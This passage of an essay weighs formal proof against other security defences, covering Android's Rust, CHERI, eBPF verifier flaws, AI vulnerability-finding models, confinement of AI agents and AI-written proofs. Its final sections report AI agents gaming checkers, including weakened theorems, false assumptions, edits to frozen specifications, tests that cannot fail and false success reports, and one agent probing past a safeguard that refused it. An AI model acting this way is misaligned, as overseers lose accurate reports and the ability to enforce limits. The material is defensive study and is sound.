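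The one near miss was a buffer overflow in an image library. Android's memory allocator had placed unusable pages around the block of memory, so the overflow could only cause a crash. Such overflows are possible because Rust lets programmers mark code as unsafe, which permits some operations that the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Android's Rust is marked this way. If those 200,000 lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as C, they would contain about 200. Rust also seems to save its users effort, which few people have claimed for proof. Google's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and they withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

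The usual reply is that attackers will move to the flaws that remain, and the Android figures allow a rough estimate of how many there are. Yearly memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), and The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* puts their share of all Android vulnerabilities at 76% and 24% in those years. That gives:

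| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities | 223 | fewer than 50 |
| All vulnerabilities | about 293 | fewer than 208 |
| Other kinds | about 70 | fewer than 158 |

If the 2024 count was only just below 50, the other kinds of vulnerability roughly doubled while memory-safety flaws fell by more than three quarters. This doesn't show that attackers switched to other flaws, because the figures count vulnerabilities that were reported, not ones that attackers used. Android may have grown, or researchers may have looked harder for other flaws. Still, eliminating every memory-safety flaw would have left more than 80% of the vulnerabilities reported in 2025, the first year that such flaws fell below 20% of the total.

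The remaining flaws are probably less useful to attackers on average. Vander Stoep calls memory-safety flaws uniquely powerful, because attackers can chain them to get past other defences. An attacker who corrupts memory can often run his own code, whereas one who finds a missing permission check may get only what that check protected, though that is enough for some purposes.

Not all of Android's code is memory-safe yet, either. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports a critical buffer overflow, fixed by Google that November, in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice. The file helps create preview images, and the flaw could let an attacker run code on the phone without its owner tapping anything. Google had not confirmed any attacks. Writing new code in Rust had not removed the flaw from this older file.

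CHERI, a design by researchers at Cambridge and SRI International, is meant to protect such old code with only small changes to it. A program normally refers to memory by a pointer, a 64-bit number, and the processor will follow any number that leads to the program's own memory. As Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* explains, a CHERI pointer is a 128-bit capability that also records where the block of memory it refers to begins and ends. The processor checks these bounds at every access, and programs can narrow them but never widen them. A separate tag bit marks the capability as genuine. The hardware clears that bit if a program writes ordinary data over the capability, so an attacker cannot forge one by overwriting it.

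The central theorem resembles seL4's authority confinement. Let reach(s) be all the capabilities that code can obtain from machine state s, including shrunken versions. In simplified form, the theorem is that if normal execution takes s to s′, then

reach(s′) ⊆ reach(s),

whatever code is running. The researchers proved this in Isabelle for an early version of CHERI and later for Morello, Arm's full-scale prototype. The proof is about the instruction set, not the chip, and a chip might depart from its instruction set. To look for such mistakes, the team generated tests automatically from the formal definition. They found several bugs in Arm's original specification and in implementations of it, though none that affected the security properties.

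CHERI therefore guarantees a weak property for unproved software through a proof about the layer underneath, much as seL4 confines an unproved copy of Linux. Neither guarantee keeps a faulty program running. When a program tries to leave its bounds, the processor stops it, which is much better than leaking a key but may not be good enough if the program was steering a helicopter.

### Attacks that cost too much

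A defence may also be adequate if it makes attacking a bad investment. Suppose an attacker pays F to find a flaw and turn it into a working exploit, and then c for each target he tries. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and brings him V. With n targets, the attack pays if

n × (pV − c) > F.

Let F be $1 million, p 20%, V $100 and c $5. The attacker makes $15 per target on average and breaks even at about 67,000 targets. If the defenders make flaws so rare that F rises to $5 million, he needs about 333,000. Reducing p can work even better, because at 5%, pV equals c and he never recovers F however many people he attacks.

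Defenders can't always get p that low. Cybernews reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes. If all the other devices installed a fix at once and the old ones stayed vulnerable, p would fall only to 8.7%. The attacker would still make $3.72 per target and break even at about 269,000 targets, a small number for a system with billions of users.

F and c also differ greatly between kinds of attack. In 2011 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed several ways to take over a car's software. In one, the attacker connected by Bluetooth after guessing a pairing code at eight or nine tries a minute, which could take about 20 hours near the car for a four-digit code. Another used the car's built-in mobile phone and needed 128 calls on average, which could be made from anywhere. Only the second would suit someone who wanted to attack cars across a whole country.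 For the same reason, HACMS covered only remote attacks. Fisher and colleagues explain that physical attacks on the same scale would need far more resources.

An attacker who wants one particular target makes a different calculation. Suppose an intelligence service would pay $50 million for the contents of one minister's phone. With n = 1 and p still at 20%, its expected gain is $10 million. Raising F from $1 million to $5 million stops the criminal who can reach only 100,000 phones, but the service goes ahead. To deter it, the defenders would have to raise F above $10 million, but they don't know what the service would pay and may not even know that it is interested.

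Attacks of this kind happen. Help Net Security's *Google fixes actively exploited Android vulnerability (CVE-2025-48595)* (2026) describes an integer overflow in Android that gives an attacker extra privileges, and quotes Google's warning that it "may be under limited, targeted exploitation". The attackers probably got selected users to install a malicious app.

Attackers also don't each have to pay the whole of F. Fisher and colleagues mention exploit kits, which criminals sell to people who could not develop an exploit themselves. One kit from 2010 combined ten known vulnerabilities. A government can likewise use one exploit on a few dozen people. F may also fall over time, for instance as AI systems get better at finding flaws.

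Even a proof would not always stop a wealthy attacker if he has several routes, because he can choose the cheapest. Suppose an attack through the kernel costs $5 million and bribing a mechanic costs $100,000. Proving the kernel correct removes the first route but does not stop an attacker who would have bribed the mechanic anyway. The last phase of HACMS considered this case. The developers added a proved geofence, a program that overrides any other software to keep the aircraft within a set area, and showed that a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malware could not make the helicopter leave that area.

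The cost argument is therefore good enough for many businesses, whose attackers want money and have other victims to choose from. It is not an adequate reply to the advocates of proof, who have a determined attacker in mind.

### A checker that attackers could fool

Linux has long relied on a partial checker where hostile users could reach it. Its eBPF facility lets people load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The kernel first passes each program to the eBPF verifier, which should reject any that might access forbidden memory or run forever. Despite its name, the verifier is an ordinary static analyser, and nobody has proved all of it correct. *SafeBPF* (2024) points out that accepted programs run in the kernel's address space without further memory checks, so a malicious program that gets past the verifier can reach everything.

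In 2021 a mistake in how the eBPF verifier tracked the range of 32-bit numbers (CVE-2021-3490) let unprivileged users read and write any kernel memory, and so make themselves administrators. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) reports 56 published vulnerabilities related to eBPF from 2010 to 2023, most of them in the verifier, and describes the verifier as too large and complex to prove correct as a whole. Kernel developers eventually disabled eBPF for unprivileged users by default. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), eBPF is now useful mainly to users who are already trusted.

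CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) explains that even a simple rule such as "no buffer overflows" can require a complicated program to enforce it, and a bug in that program cancels the guarantee. The same could happen with the Rust compiler, which nobody has proved correct either. But Google's programmers are not trying to fool their compiler the way people who loaded malicious eBPF programs were trying to fool the verifier.

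The verifier also makes the opposite mistake and rejects safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record has u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it cannot go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the range of each number separately. Because the starting position and the length can each be as high as 800, it calculates that the second record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

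A research project called BCF lets the user supply a proof in such cases. The verifier produces the formula

φ = P ∧ ¬C,

where P describes what is true at that point in the program and C is the safety condition. Here φ says that u is between 0 and 800 *and* that u + (800 − u) is greater than 800. If no value of u makes φ true, the access is safe. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that φ is impossible, and a checker inside the kernel examines it. In this example the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

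The kernel then has to trust the checker, about 5,000 lines of C, instead of the solver. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while formalising the checker. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, some steps accepted the user's conclusion without checking it, and some errors made the kernel access memory out of bounds. They showed that a user could forge a proof to get an unsafe program accepted.

In November 2026 they presented a replacement, Keel, with machine-checked proofs in Lean. The main theorem is that Keel accepts a proof only if φ is impossible. Other theorems show that its C code, about 6,600 lines, causes no memory errors and that its time and memory use grows at most in proportion to input size, so nobody can stall the kernel with a small malicious proof. Keel rejects the forged proofs. On 1,891 test proofs, it accepted every proof the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones the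 old checker had refused. Inside the kernel, it was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker.

Keel still depends on the eBPF verifier to determine when a proof is needed and to produce the formula φ. If the verifier wrongly classifies an access as safe, as it did in 2021, no proof will be required and Keel will have nothing to check. If the verifier produces the wrong formula, Keel may correctly confirm that this formula is impossible without showing that the access is safe. Removing the verifier from the trusted computing base would require a proof for every safety condition in a program and a trustworthy way to generate those conditions.

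Even a perfect verifier would leave gaps, because it checks only some properties and only one layer of the system. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug in programs that the verifier accepts, such as carrying on after a kernel function has reported an error. Its tool found 137 places in 115 programs where the code did not check for such an error. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) adds that the compiler may introduce errors when it turns an accepted program into machine code.

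### Which gaps an attacker can use

An unproved part is dangerous if an attacker can influence it and its failure would give him something the design is supposed to deny him. On the helicopter, he could freely influence the camera software, but if it failed, the owner lost only the camera. The cryptography component, however, handles messages from outside and decides which commands reach the flight computer, so a mistake in it could give him control of the aircraft. Ivory ruled out memory errors in that component, but not a wrong decision about whom to trust. Klein and colleagues assumed in their analysis that the component worked correctly, and a further proof would have been more valuable there than anywhere in the camera software.

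Whether incomplete proof is enough also depends on what the owner needs. An attacker in the network code cannot forge a command, but he can cut the aircraft off from the ground by discarding every packet. That is harmless if the owner only needs to keep strangers from flying the aircraft, but serious if the operator must be able to call it back.

Some of a checker's errors are more dangerous than others. When the eBPF verifier rejects a safe program, the programmer has to rewrite it, but an attacker gains nothing. When it accepts an unsafe one, an attacker who is allowed to load programs may gain control of the whole machine. Kernel developers made most of the verifier's remaining errors much less dangerous, without finding them, by restricting eBPF to trusted users, though this meant giving up a feature that many people wanted.

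Changing the design can sometimes make a missing property harmless too, without extending the proof. For example, memory safety doesn't protect a password that shares a block with a client's own data. But if the server keeps each user's data in a separate block and gives the client's code a CHERI capability only for the client's own block, any attempt by that code to read another user's password goes out of bounds, and memory safety alone is enough to stop it.

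Gaps in lower layers are harder to contain, because the isolation itself depends on those layers. No arrangement of partitions on seL4 helps if a program in one partition can flip bits in the kernel's memory. The owner can choose better memory chips, put the critical software on a separate computer, or keep untrusted code off the machine, but none of these is a proof about software.

The claim that proof is necessary is therefore strongest for components that handle hostile input and stand between the attacker and his target, when nothing else would limit the damage if they failed. The eBPF verifier was such a component, and its record is an example of how badly an unproved one can perform. But the verifier is large and keeps changing, so its record is weak evidence about a small, stable component that people have tested for years.

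## AI systems as attackers, as confined adversaries and as writers of proofs

Years of testing that found few flaws can be a reason to leave a component unproved, but how good a reason depends on how hard people searched. In 2026, AI systems began to search for flaws in a new way and at a low price. AI also bears on the case for proof because some of the programs people now want to confine are AI agents, and because AI agents now write many of the proofs.

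### Old flaws at a low price

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it kept from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tested it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The researchers put a program and its source code into a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test possible flaws, and reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with an input that triggered it. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial.

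One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the security-minded operating system that Ozment and Schechter had studied. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes of a connection with 32-bit numbers that wrap back to zero. OpenBSD therefore decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round. One piece of code was safe only if no number could come both before the start of a gap in the received data and after the highest byte received so far, but some numbers can. On a clock face, if the gap starts at 1 and the highest byte is at 3, then 8 comes before 1, because it is five hours back and seven forward, and also after 3, because it is five hours forward and seven back.

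Genuine numbers are always close together, so this never happens by accident. But when the other computer reported which range of bytes it had received, OpenBSD did not check the start of the range. An attacker could choose a start about halfway round the circle and crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

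The other well-known example is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so heavily that there are research papers on how to do it. A video frame consists of slices, and FFmpeg kept a table of which slice owned each part of the frame. The table's entries were 16-bit numbers, with 65,535 meaning "no slice yet", but the slice counter had 32 bits. In a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one was numbered 65,535, so FFmpeg treated unassigned parts of the table as belonging to that slice and wrote out of bounds. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame. A fuzzer that often substitutes −1, which has the same 16-bit pattern as 65,535, would probably not have helped, because the slice number is not stored in the file. The decoder gets it by counting slices, so the file has to contain all 65,536. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

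Both flaws survived because nobody tests that far from normal use, but a reader who asks what happens when a number wraps around can see them. They support the premise that attackers will find what defenders leave unchecked, even in code that careful people have reviewed for decades. They are weaker evidence about very small components, since OpenBSD and FFmpeg are both large.

Cheap search can also reduce the number of targets an attacker needs to recover his costs. In the earlier example, a criminal who made $15 per target on average had to reach about 67,000 targets to recover the $1 million he spent on an exploit. If the exploit cost $20,000, he would need only about 1,300. This comparison is simplified, because the OpenBSD flaw only crashes machines, and taking control of a machine usually requires much more work. But Mythos Preview can do some of that work. Starting from flaws that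 Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced working exploits 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts.

### False alarms

Outsiders could check little of this at first. Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. When it published its account, the software's maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of its findings, and Anthropic kept the rest secret. It published cryptographic hashes of some reports so that it could later show it had them at the time.

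In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie say that the public had seen only selected successes from Anthropic's model. Anthropic reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but it did not report how often the model's unfiltered output flagged sound code as vulnerable. Schneier and Lie note that similar models which detect nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in code that has already been patched.

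The false-positive rate matters because flaws are rare. Suppose that 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a flaw, and that a model recognises 90% of the flawed functions but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will report nine real flaws and about 500 false ones, and somebody has to tell them apart.

For memory errors, a machine can do that. The researchers ran each triggering input under a tool that detects such errors, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false alarm get past it. All 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had earlier sent to Firefox's developers were also genuine. So Schneier and Lie's objection has less force for memory errors than for flaws of logic, such as a missing permission check, which no general tool can confirm. False alarms also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can test each supposed flaw on his own copy of the program and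 ignore the failures, but a maintainer has to investigate every report from strangers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only a few months earlier, open-source projects knew AI-written bug reports mainly as a nuisance.

Schneier and Lie raise a second doubt. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably worse on medical devices or industrial control systems. The companies that Anthropic first gave access to mostly make the popular kind of software. An attacker who knows a neglected field well could supply the expertise that the model lacks and find flaws in software that no defender has used the model to search.

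### Exploits with the defences on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a larger and more open test, built from 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, AI agents received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to exploit it. To succeed, an agent had to run code with privileges it should not have had and fetch a secret value that it could not reach in any other way. Other AI models then checked whether it had used the intended flaw.

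The researchers first switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's memory at random addresses so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Then they repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. The two best agents were Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits of the given flaw, defences off | 157 | 120 |
| Of these, flaws also exploited with defences on | 45 | 21 |
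| Exploits that used a different flaw, defences off | 69 | 90 |

Defences with no proof behind them therefore stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. They are clearly worth having, but they do not keep out an attacker who can choose among many flaws. Their effectiveness also varies a lot. In ordinary programs, 25 of Mythos Preview's 107 exploits survived, compared with 17 of 38 in V8.

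The last row of the table is the most relevant to the argument for proof. ExploitGym gives agents a flaw to exploit, so it was not designed to measure how well they discover new ones. Yet many agents found a more useful flaw nearby and used it instead. In a few cases, an agent decided that the given flaw was unusable, then read the code or ran a fuzzer until it found another. Repairing only the reported flaw would not have stopped these agents.

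The figures probably underestimate what a patient attacker could do. Each agent had one attempt and no specialised tools, and Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits when the researchers let it run for six hours. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. The test is not fully independent, because employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among its authors and Anthropic helped to run Mythos Preview, but the academic researchers designed it. They also switched off the companies' safety filters. GPT-5.5 had no success with OpenAI's filters on, but those filters don't stop attackers who use a model without them.

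### Whether defenders can search first

Galois argues that defenders who rely on patching will lose any race between bug-finding models, because an attacker needs only one bug. It cites Firefox as a warning, since Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois wants developers to prove critical components correct instead, and calls such a proof "the last patch you need". The company builds verification tools, so it would benefit if developers followed this advice.

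Mozilla drew the opposite lesson from the same events. Its developers had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security-sensitive bugs, which they fixed in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), 180 of the 271 were serious enough that a user could be attacked just by visiting a malicious web page. In 2025 Mozilla had fixed an average of 21.5 bugs a month. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, he argues that the defects are finite and defenders can now find them all. Mozilla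 had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher could not have found.

In Ross Anderson's calculation, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, so Galois and Mozilla could each be right about a different stage. The number of bugs fixed does not show which stage Firefox has reached. Biologists face a similar problem when they want to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch carry marks. Suppose that a second, independent search finds 100 old flaws in the version of Firefox that Mozilla first searched. If 80 of them are among the 271, the total is about

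271 × 100 / 80 ≈ 339,

and the two searches together have found most of them. If only 20 are, the total is about 1,355, and more than a thousand remain. Even the second figure could be too low, because AI models that learned from similar data will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. Mozilla would need some such estimate, or a long decline in new findings, to know that it was close to finding them all. Its developers also keep adding new code.

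Defenders have one advantage: they can search a program before they release it. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favour defenders in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, but they think attackers may benefit first. The obstacle in the meantime is repair, which can lag far behind discovery. By April, maintainers had patched only a tiny share of Anthropic's findings, and users must then install the patches. Many projects lack paid staff who can drop other work to make repairs, as Mozilla's did.

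A developer who has proved that FFmpeg's decoder never writes outside its memory can stop looking for flaws of that kind, even if better models arrive next year. But Galois proposes to prove components such as memory isolation, access control and cryptography, not a whole browser in the near future. Until somebody proves a whole browser, Mozilla will have to keep finding and patching flaws.

The case for proof is stronger for the layer that keeps programs apart. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a hypervisor written in a memory-safe language. Code that controls hardware has to handle raw addresses somewhere, and the flaw was in a part marked unsafe. It allowed a malicious customer to write to the host program's memory, although the model did not turn this into a working exploit. Using a memory-safe language therefore did not rule out memory errors in the kind of component where failure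 matters most.

### Confining an AI agent

Virtual machines and similar containers also hold AI agents, which may write and run programs. In 2026, agents that companies were testing reached external systems they had no permission to enter. The software confining such an agent has to withstand a capable attacker who starts on the inside, largely regardless of whether the agent is malicious, confused or just determined to finish its task.

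People can try to prove either that the infrastructure confines whatever runs inside it or that the AI system itself will behave well.

Verifying the software that confines an AI system extends what seL4's developers have already done. Their integrity theorem assumes the attacker may control every instruction in a component, so it applies equally whether a person or an AI chose the instructions, however clever they were. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) favours this approach. Its proposals for formal verification concern the hypervisors, networks, access controls and logs around AI agents, because people will be able to watch only a small part of what many fast agents do. It also warns against relying on one agent to review another, since models with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes.

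The leaders and experts behind that agenda ranked formal verification ninth in importance, well below information sharing and a system of permissions for agents, and left it out of the ten most cost-effective priorities. So they hardly regard it as the only adequate defence. If anything, their interests would have inclined them away from that view, because one author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents and might profit from the recommendation.

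One of the proposed projects is to prove an upper limit on how much data an agent can send out. Suppose a company wants to prevent an agent from stealing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and the weights take up a terabyte. If verified network equipment lets out no more than one gigabyte a day, the theft will take at least 1,000 days, or at least 100 if the agent can compress the weights to a tenth of their size. Nobody has to understand the agent's motives to prove this limit, and the company can change the weights or notice the traffic in the meantime. But the limit doesn't protect small secrets such as a 32-byte encryption key, which the agent could send out almost instantly.

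The limit also applies only to the channels in the model. As with seL4, the theorem would not cover an agent that could flip memory bits with Rowhammer or signal through the timing of its work. And a useful agent needs permitted channels. If its job is to write software, people or machines will run what it writes, perhaps with more privileges than the agent has. A theorem can guarantee that the agent changes only the files it is allowed to change, but not that the contents of those files are harmless.

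### Proving that the AI itself is safe

Some researchers want to close that gap by proving how the AI system will behave. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) made the boldest case in *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks). They argue that testing is unreliable when a machine is cleverer than its testers, but that even the cleverest machine cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They conclude that computers should run a powerful program only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements.

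An untrusted AI can search for these proofs while a small, trusted program checks them, because a proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. Neural networks are especially difficult to verify because their billions of weights come from training and contain no readable algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI tools will be able to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program whose properties can be proved.

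Part of their claim is true almost by definition, because if a guarantee means a mathematical proof, then only a proof gives one. The controversial parts are that people should accept nothing less and that a proof would be enough. The appeal to impossibility does not settle this, because a theorem only rules out sequences of events in a model of the system. An AI system that found a new hardware effect like Rowhammer would not be doing anything mathematically impossible.

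David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, stated the programme more carefully in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their kind of guarantee has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. The certificate may only bound the risk, for example by showing that the probability of an unacceptable effect is at most ε.

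This makes it easy to see what the certificate is worth. Let δ be the probability that the world model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ,

since harm can come about either although the model is right, which has a probability of at most ε, or in a case where the model is wrong. If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the bound is about 1%. A certificate a thousand times stronger would leave it at about 1%. Once the proof is good, almost all the remaining risk comes from the model, and δ is a number that somebody has to estimate.

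Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will have a good enough model of the dangers people worry about most. A program runs in a computer that engineers designed to be predictable, whereas a disease spreads through human bodies and societies, which nobody designed or can describe precisely. Even perfect equations would not be enough, because a prediction also needs data about the present state of the world, most of which nobody has measured. More intelligence would not supply the missing data. He added that a proof about an AI system, unlike a proof in mathematics, cannot be checked from a distance, because somebody has to inspect the machine to confirm that it is running the program the proof covers.

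A machine that makes DNA to order illustrates his main objection. A developer could prove that its software refuses every sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. To prove that it refuses every sequence that could make people ill, the developer would need a model of how any stretch of DNA might affect a human body. The first proof would be useful, but an intelligent attacker would look for a harmful sequence that is not on the list.

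Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an incomplete world model. The model can leave open whatever its makers don't know, so that the proof has to cover every possibility, and a monitor can switch the AI system to a safer mode when events depart from the model's predictions. This lowers δ, but the more possibilities the model leaves open, the fewer useful actions anyone can prove safe. The approach therefore looks most promising for systems with a narrow job in surroundings that engineers understand, such as controlling machinery, and least promising for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

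Dickson's objection is much weaker against proofs about infrastructure. Proving a limit on outgoing data requires a model of the computers and the network, but not of disease or human behaviour. Such a model can be wrong too, as Spectre showed, but engineers can test it against real equipment. However, the theorem guarantees much less. It covers only what the AI system can reach, so people must still judge whether what the system does within those limits is safe.

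### A verified compiler in six weeks

All these plans call for far more proof than experts could write by hand, and AI systems are starting to write it. Metz, in the *New York Times*, describes a group of start-ups that want to verify the world's software with AI. One of them, &Truth, is led by Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who also co-wrote the guaranteed-safety proposal. It aims to do in hours or days what takes experts years.

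A new version of CompCert, the verified C compiler, may be the best measure of how far AI proof-writing has come. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert, directing many AI agents in parallel, moved its verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The first verified version of CompCert had taken about three person-years. The agents turned 149,038 lines of Rocq into 391,963 lines of Lean and completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction, and most of the rest were about organising the work.

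The comparison with three person-years overstates the agents' achievement, because they could copy from the finished original and did not have to invent the proofs. They also used a lot of computation, processing at least 83.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), although most of these were repeated readings of the same text.

To let many agents work at once, the team had them translate all the definitions and theorem statements first and most of the proofs later. When other agents compared the translation with the original, they found that 1,091 theorem statements had been replaced with "True". For instance, a theorem meant to state that a compiler stage preserves the meaning of every program would then guarantee nothing about that stage. Lean accepts a one-step proof of "True", and the translated code had compiled without errors. Without the comparison,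 the project could have completed every proof and still lacked a large part of its intended guarantee.

A translation mistake that makes a theorem claim too much is easier to catch than one that makes it claim too little, because false statements resist proof while weak ones can be proved without trouble. For example, one theorem about floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions, holds only if the precision is greater than zero and less than the maximum exponent. The translation lost these two conditions. The agents could not prove the resulting statement and eventually constructed a counterexample, with a precision of 2 and a maximum exponent of 1.

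So the team spent most of its effort on the content of the theorems. Reviewing and repairing the translation used about 59% of the recorded tokens. Nobody has proved that the Lean version means the same as the Rocq version. The evidence that they match is 11 broad rounds of review and tests in which the two compilers produced identical intermediate code for more than 18,000 programs. As in the original CompCert, the parts that read the C text and turn the final assembly code into a running program are unverified.

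Tests on the finished compiler gave some evidence that agents that can write verified software can also maintain it. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours with each version and asked it to make the compiled programs faster without breaking the correctness theorem. On a set of 29 small programs, the best Lean version cut running time by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert, and the best Rocq version by 2.3%. The agent completed 106 candidates with all their proofs in Lean and 40 in Rocq. One trial of each is weak evidence about which proof assistant is better. But the results suggest that the slow repair of proofs, which had made seL4 so laborious to change, may stop being much of an obstacle.

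### Satisfying the checker without doing the job

Nothing suggests that the agents reduced those theorems to "True" to cheat. But developers often train or instruct AI agents to get a program past a verifier, and an agent can do that without making the program correct. The crudest way is to tell the verifier to assume something false, as in Kobeissi's Ed25519 example. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that a model in one project learned to use this trick, and that filters in another project rejected 12% of the proposed proofs as unsafe.

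An agent might also exploit a bug in the verifier, as people did with Lean's soundness bugs. Many verifiers are more exposed than Lean because they don't check a proof. They accept a program if an automatic solver reports that no values make it go wrong. Anyone can check values that the solver finds, but people have to trust its report that none exist.

Philipp's remedy is to demand a certificate. Suppose a formula requires all four of these at once: x or y; x or not y; not x or y; not x or not y. A certificate for the answer "impossible" needs two steps. If x were false, the first condition would make y true and the second would make it false, so x must be true. But then the third makes y true and the fourth makes it false. A short program can check these steps without searching, and one can prove that program correct.

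AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote such checkers and proved that they never accept a false certificate. For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers, one in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. No human reviewed the code or the proofs. The verification of three of these checkers and 17 small examples depended on 3,726 solver answers, all of which the checkers then confirmed. The agents also found wrong "impossible" answers from z3, the most widely used solver of this kind, and from four other solvers, though some only in unusual settings.

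Older checkers also had bugs. One popular program, drat-trim, treats numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. If a problem requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the second requirement is written as −010, drat-trim reads it as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false and wrongly confirms that no solution exists.

### Protecting the specification

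Once reliable checkers examine the proofs, the easiest way for an agent to pass is to change what it has to prove. In Philipp's system, a human and several AI agents review each specification, which is then frozen. The agents that write the code can report that a frozen specification is unworkable, but they are not supposed to be able to edit it.

To test this, Philipp's agents planted known forms of cheating in the project and recorded what got through:

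| Form of cheating | Variants | Accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Mismatch between the question and what the solver received | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
| False verdict printed after a correct check | 3 | 3 |

The tools that examined certificates and translations stopped every attempt to get past them. All the failures were in the ordinary, unproved software that enforced the rules. For example, it blocked changes to a specification through the usual editing tools but not through simple typed commands. The bugs in HACL\* and CompCert were also mostly in the parts the proofs did not cover, but here the agents inside the system had a reason to look for such bugs.

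After repairs, the system stopped every variant in the table. This result is weaker evidence than the first, because the developers already knew the attacks when they made the repairs, and one of the agents had drawn up the list. The enforcing software runs under the same user account as the agents it restrains, so a determined agent could still disable it. One agent that was only trying to tidy up looked for a way around a safeguard that had refused its request, and a separate permission system had to stop it. Philipp suggests moving the enforcement out of the agents' reach, which is again a problem of confinement.

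Freezing a specification preserves its mistakes. Philipp's specification for one of the checkers requires that if the checker accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. A checker that secretly rejected valid certificates whenever its input contained a certain pattern would satisfy this, as would one that copied all its input to an outsider, and every proof would still succeed. Somebody could also require the checker to accept every valid certificate and output nothing except its verdict, but only after noticing that these requirements were missing.

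AI reviewers can help find such omissions. The formal description of how one verifier translates programs failed four of its six reviews, and in the fourth a reviewing agent built a false claim that the system accepted as fully checked. The agents that wrote the description had reported complete success every time. But all of Philipp's agents came from one family of models, and he concedes that reviewers who work separately may still make the same errors. He therefore leaves the final judgement of each specification to a human. DeepMind's team did the same with the specifications for Signal. As proofs become easier to produce, people will have many more specifications to read.
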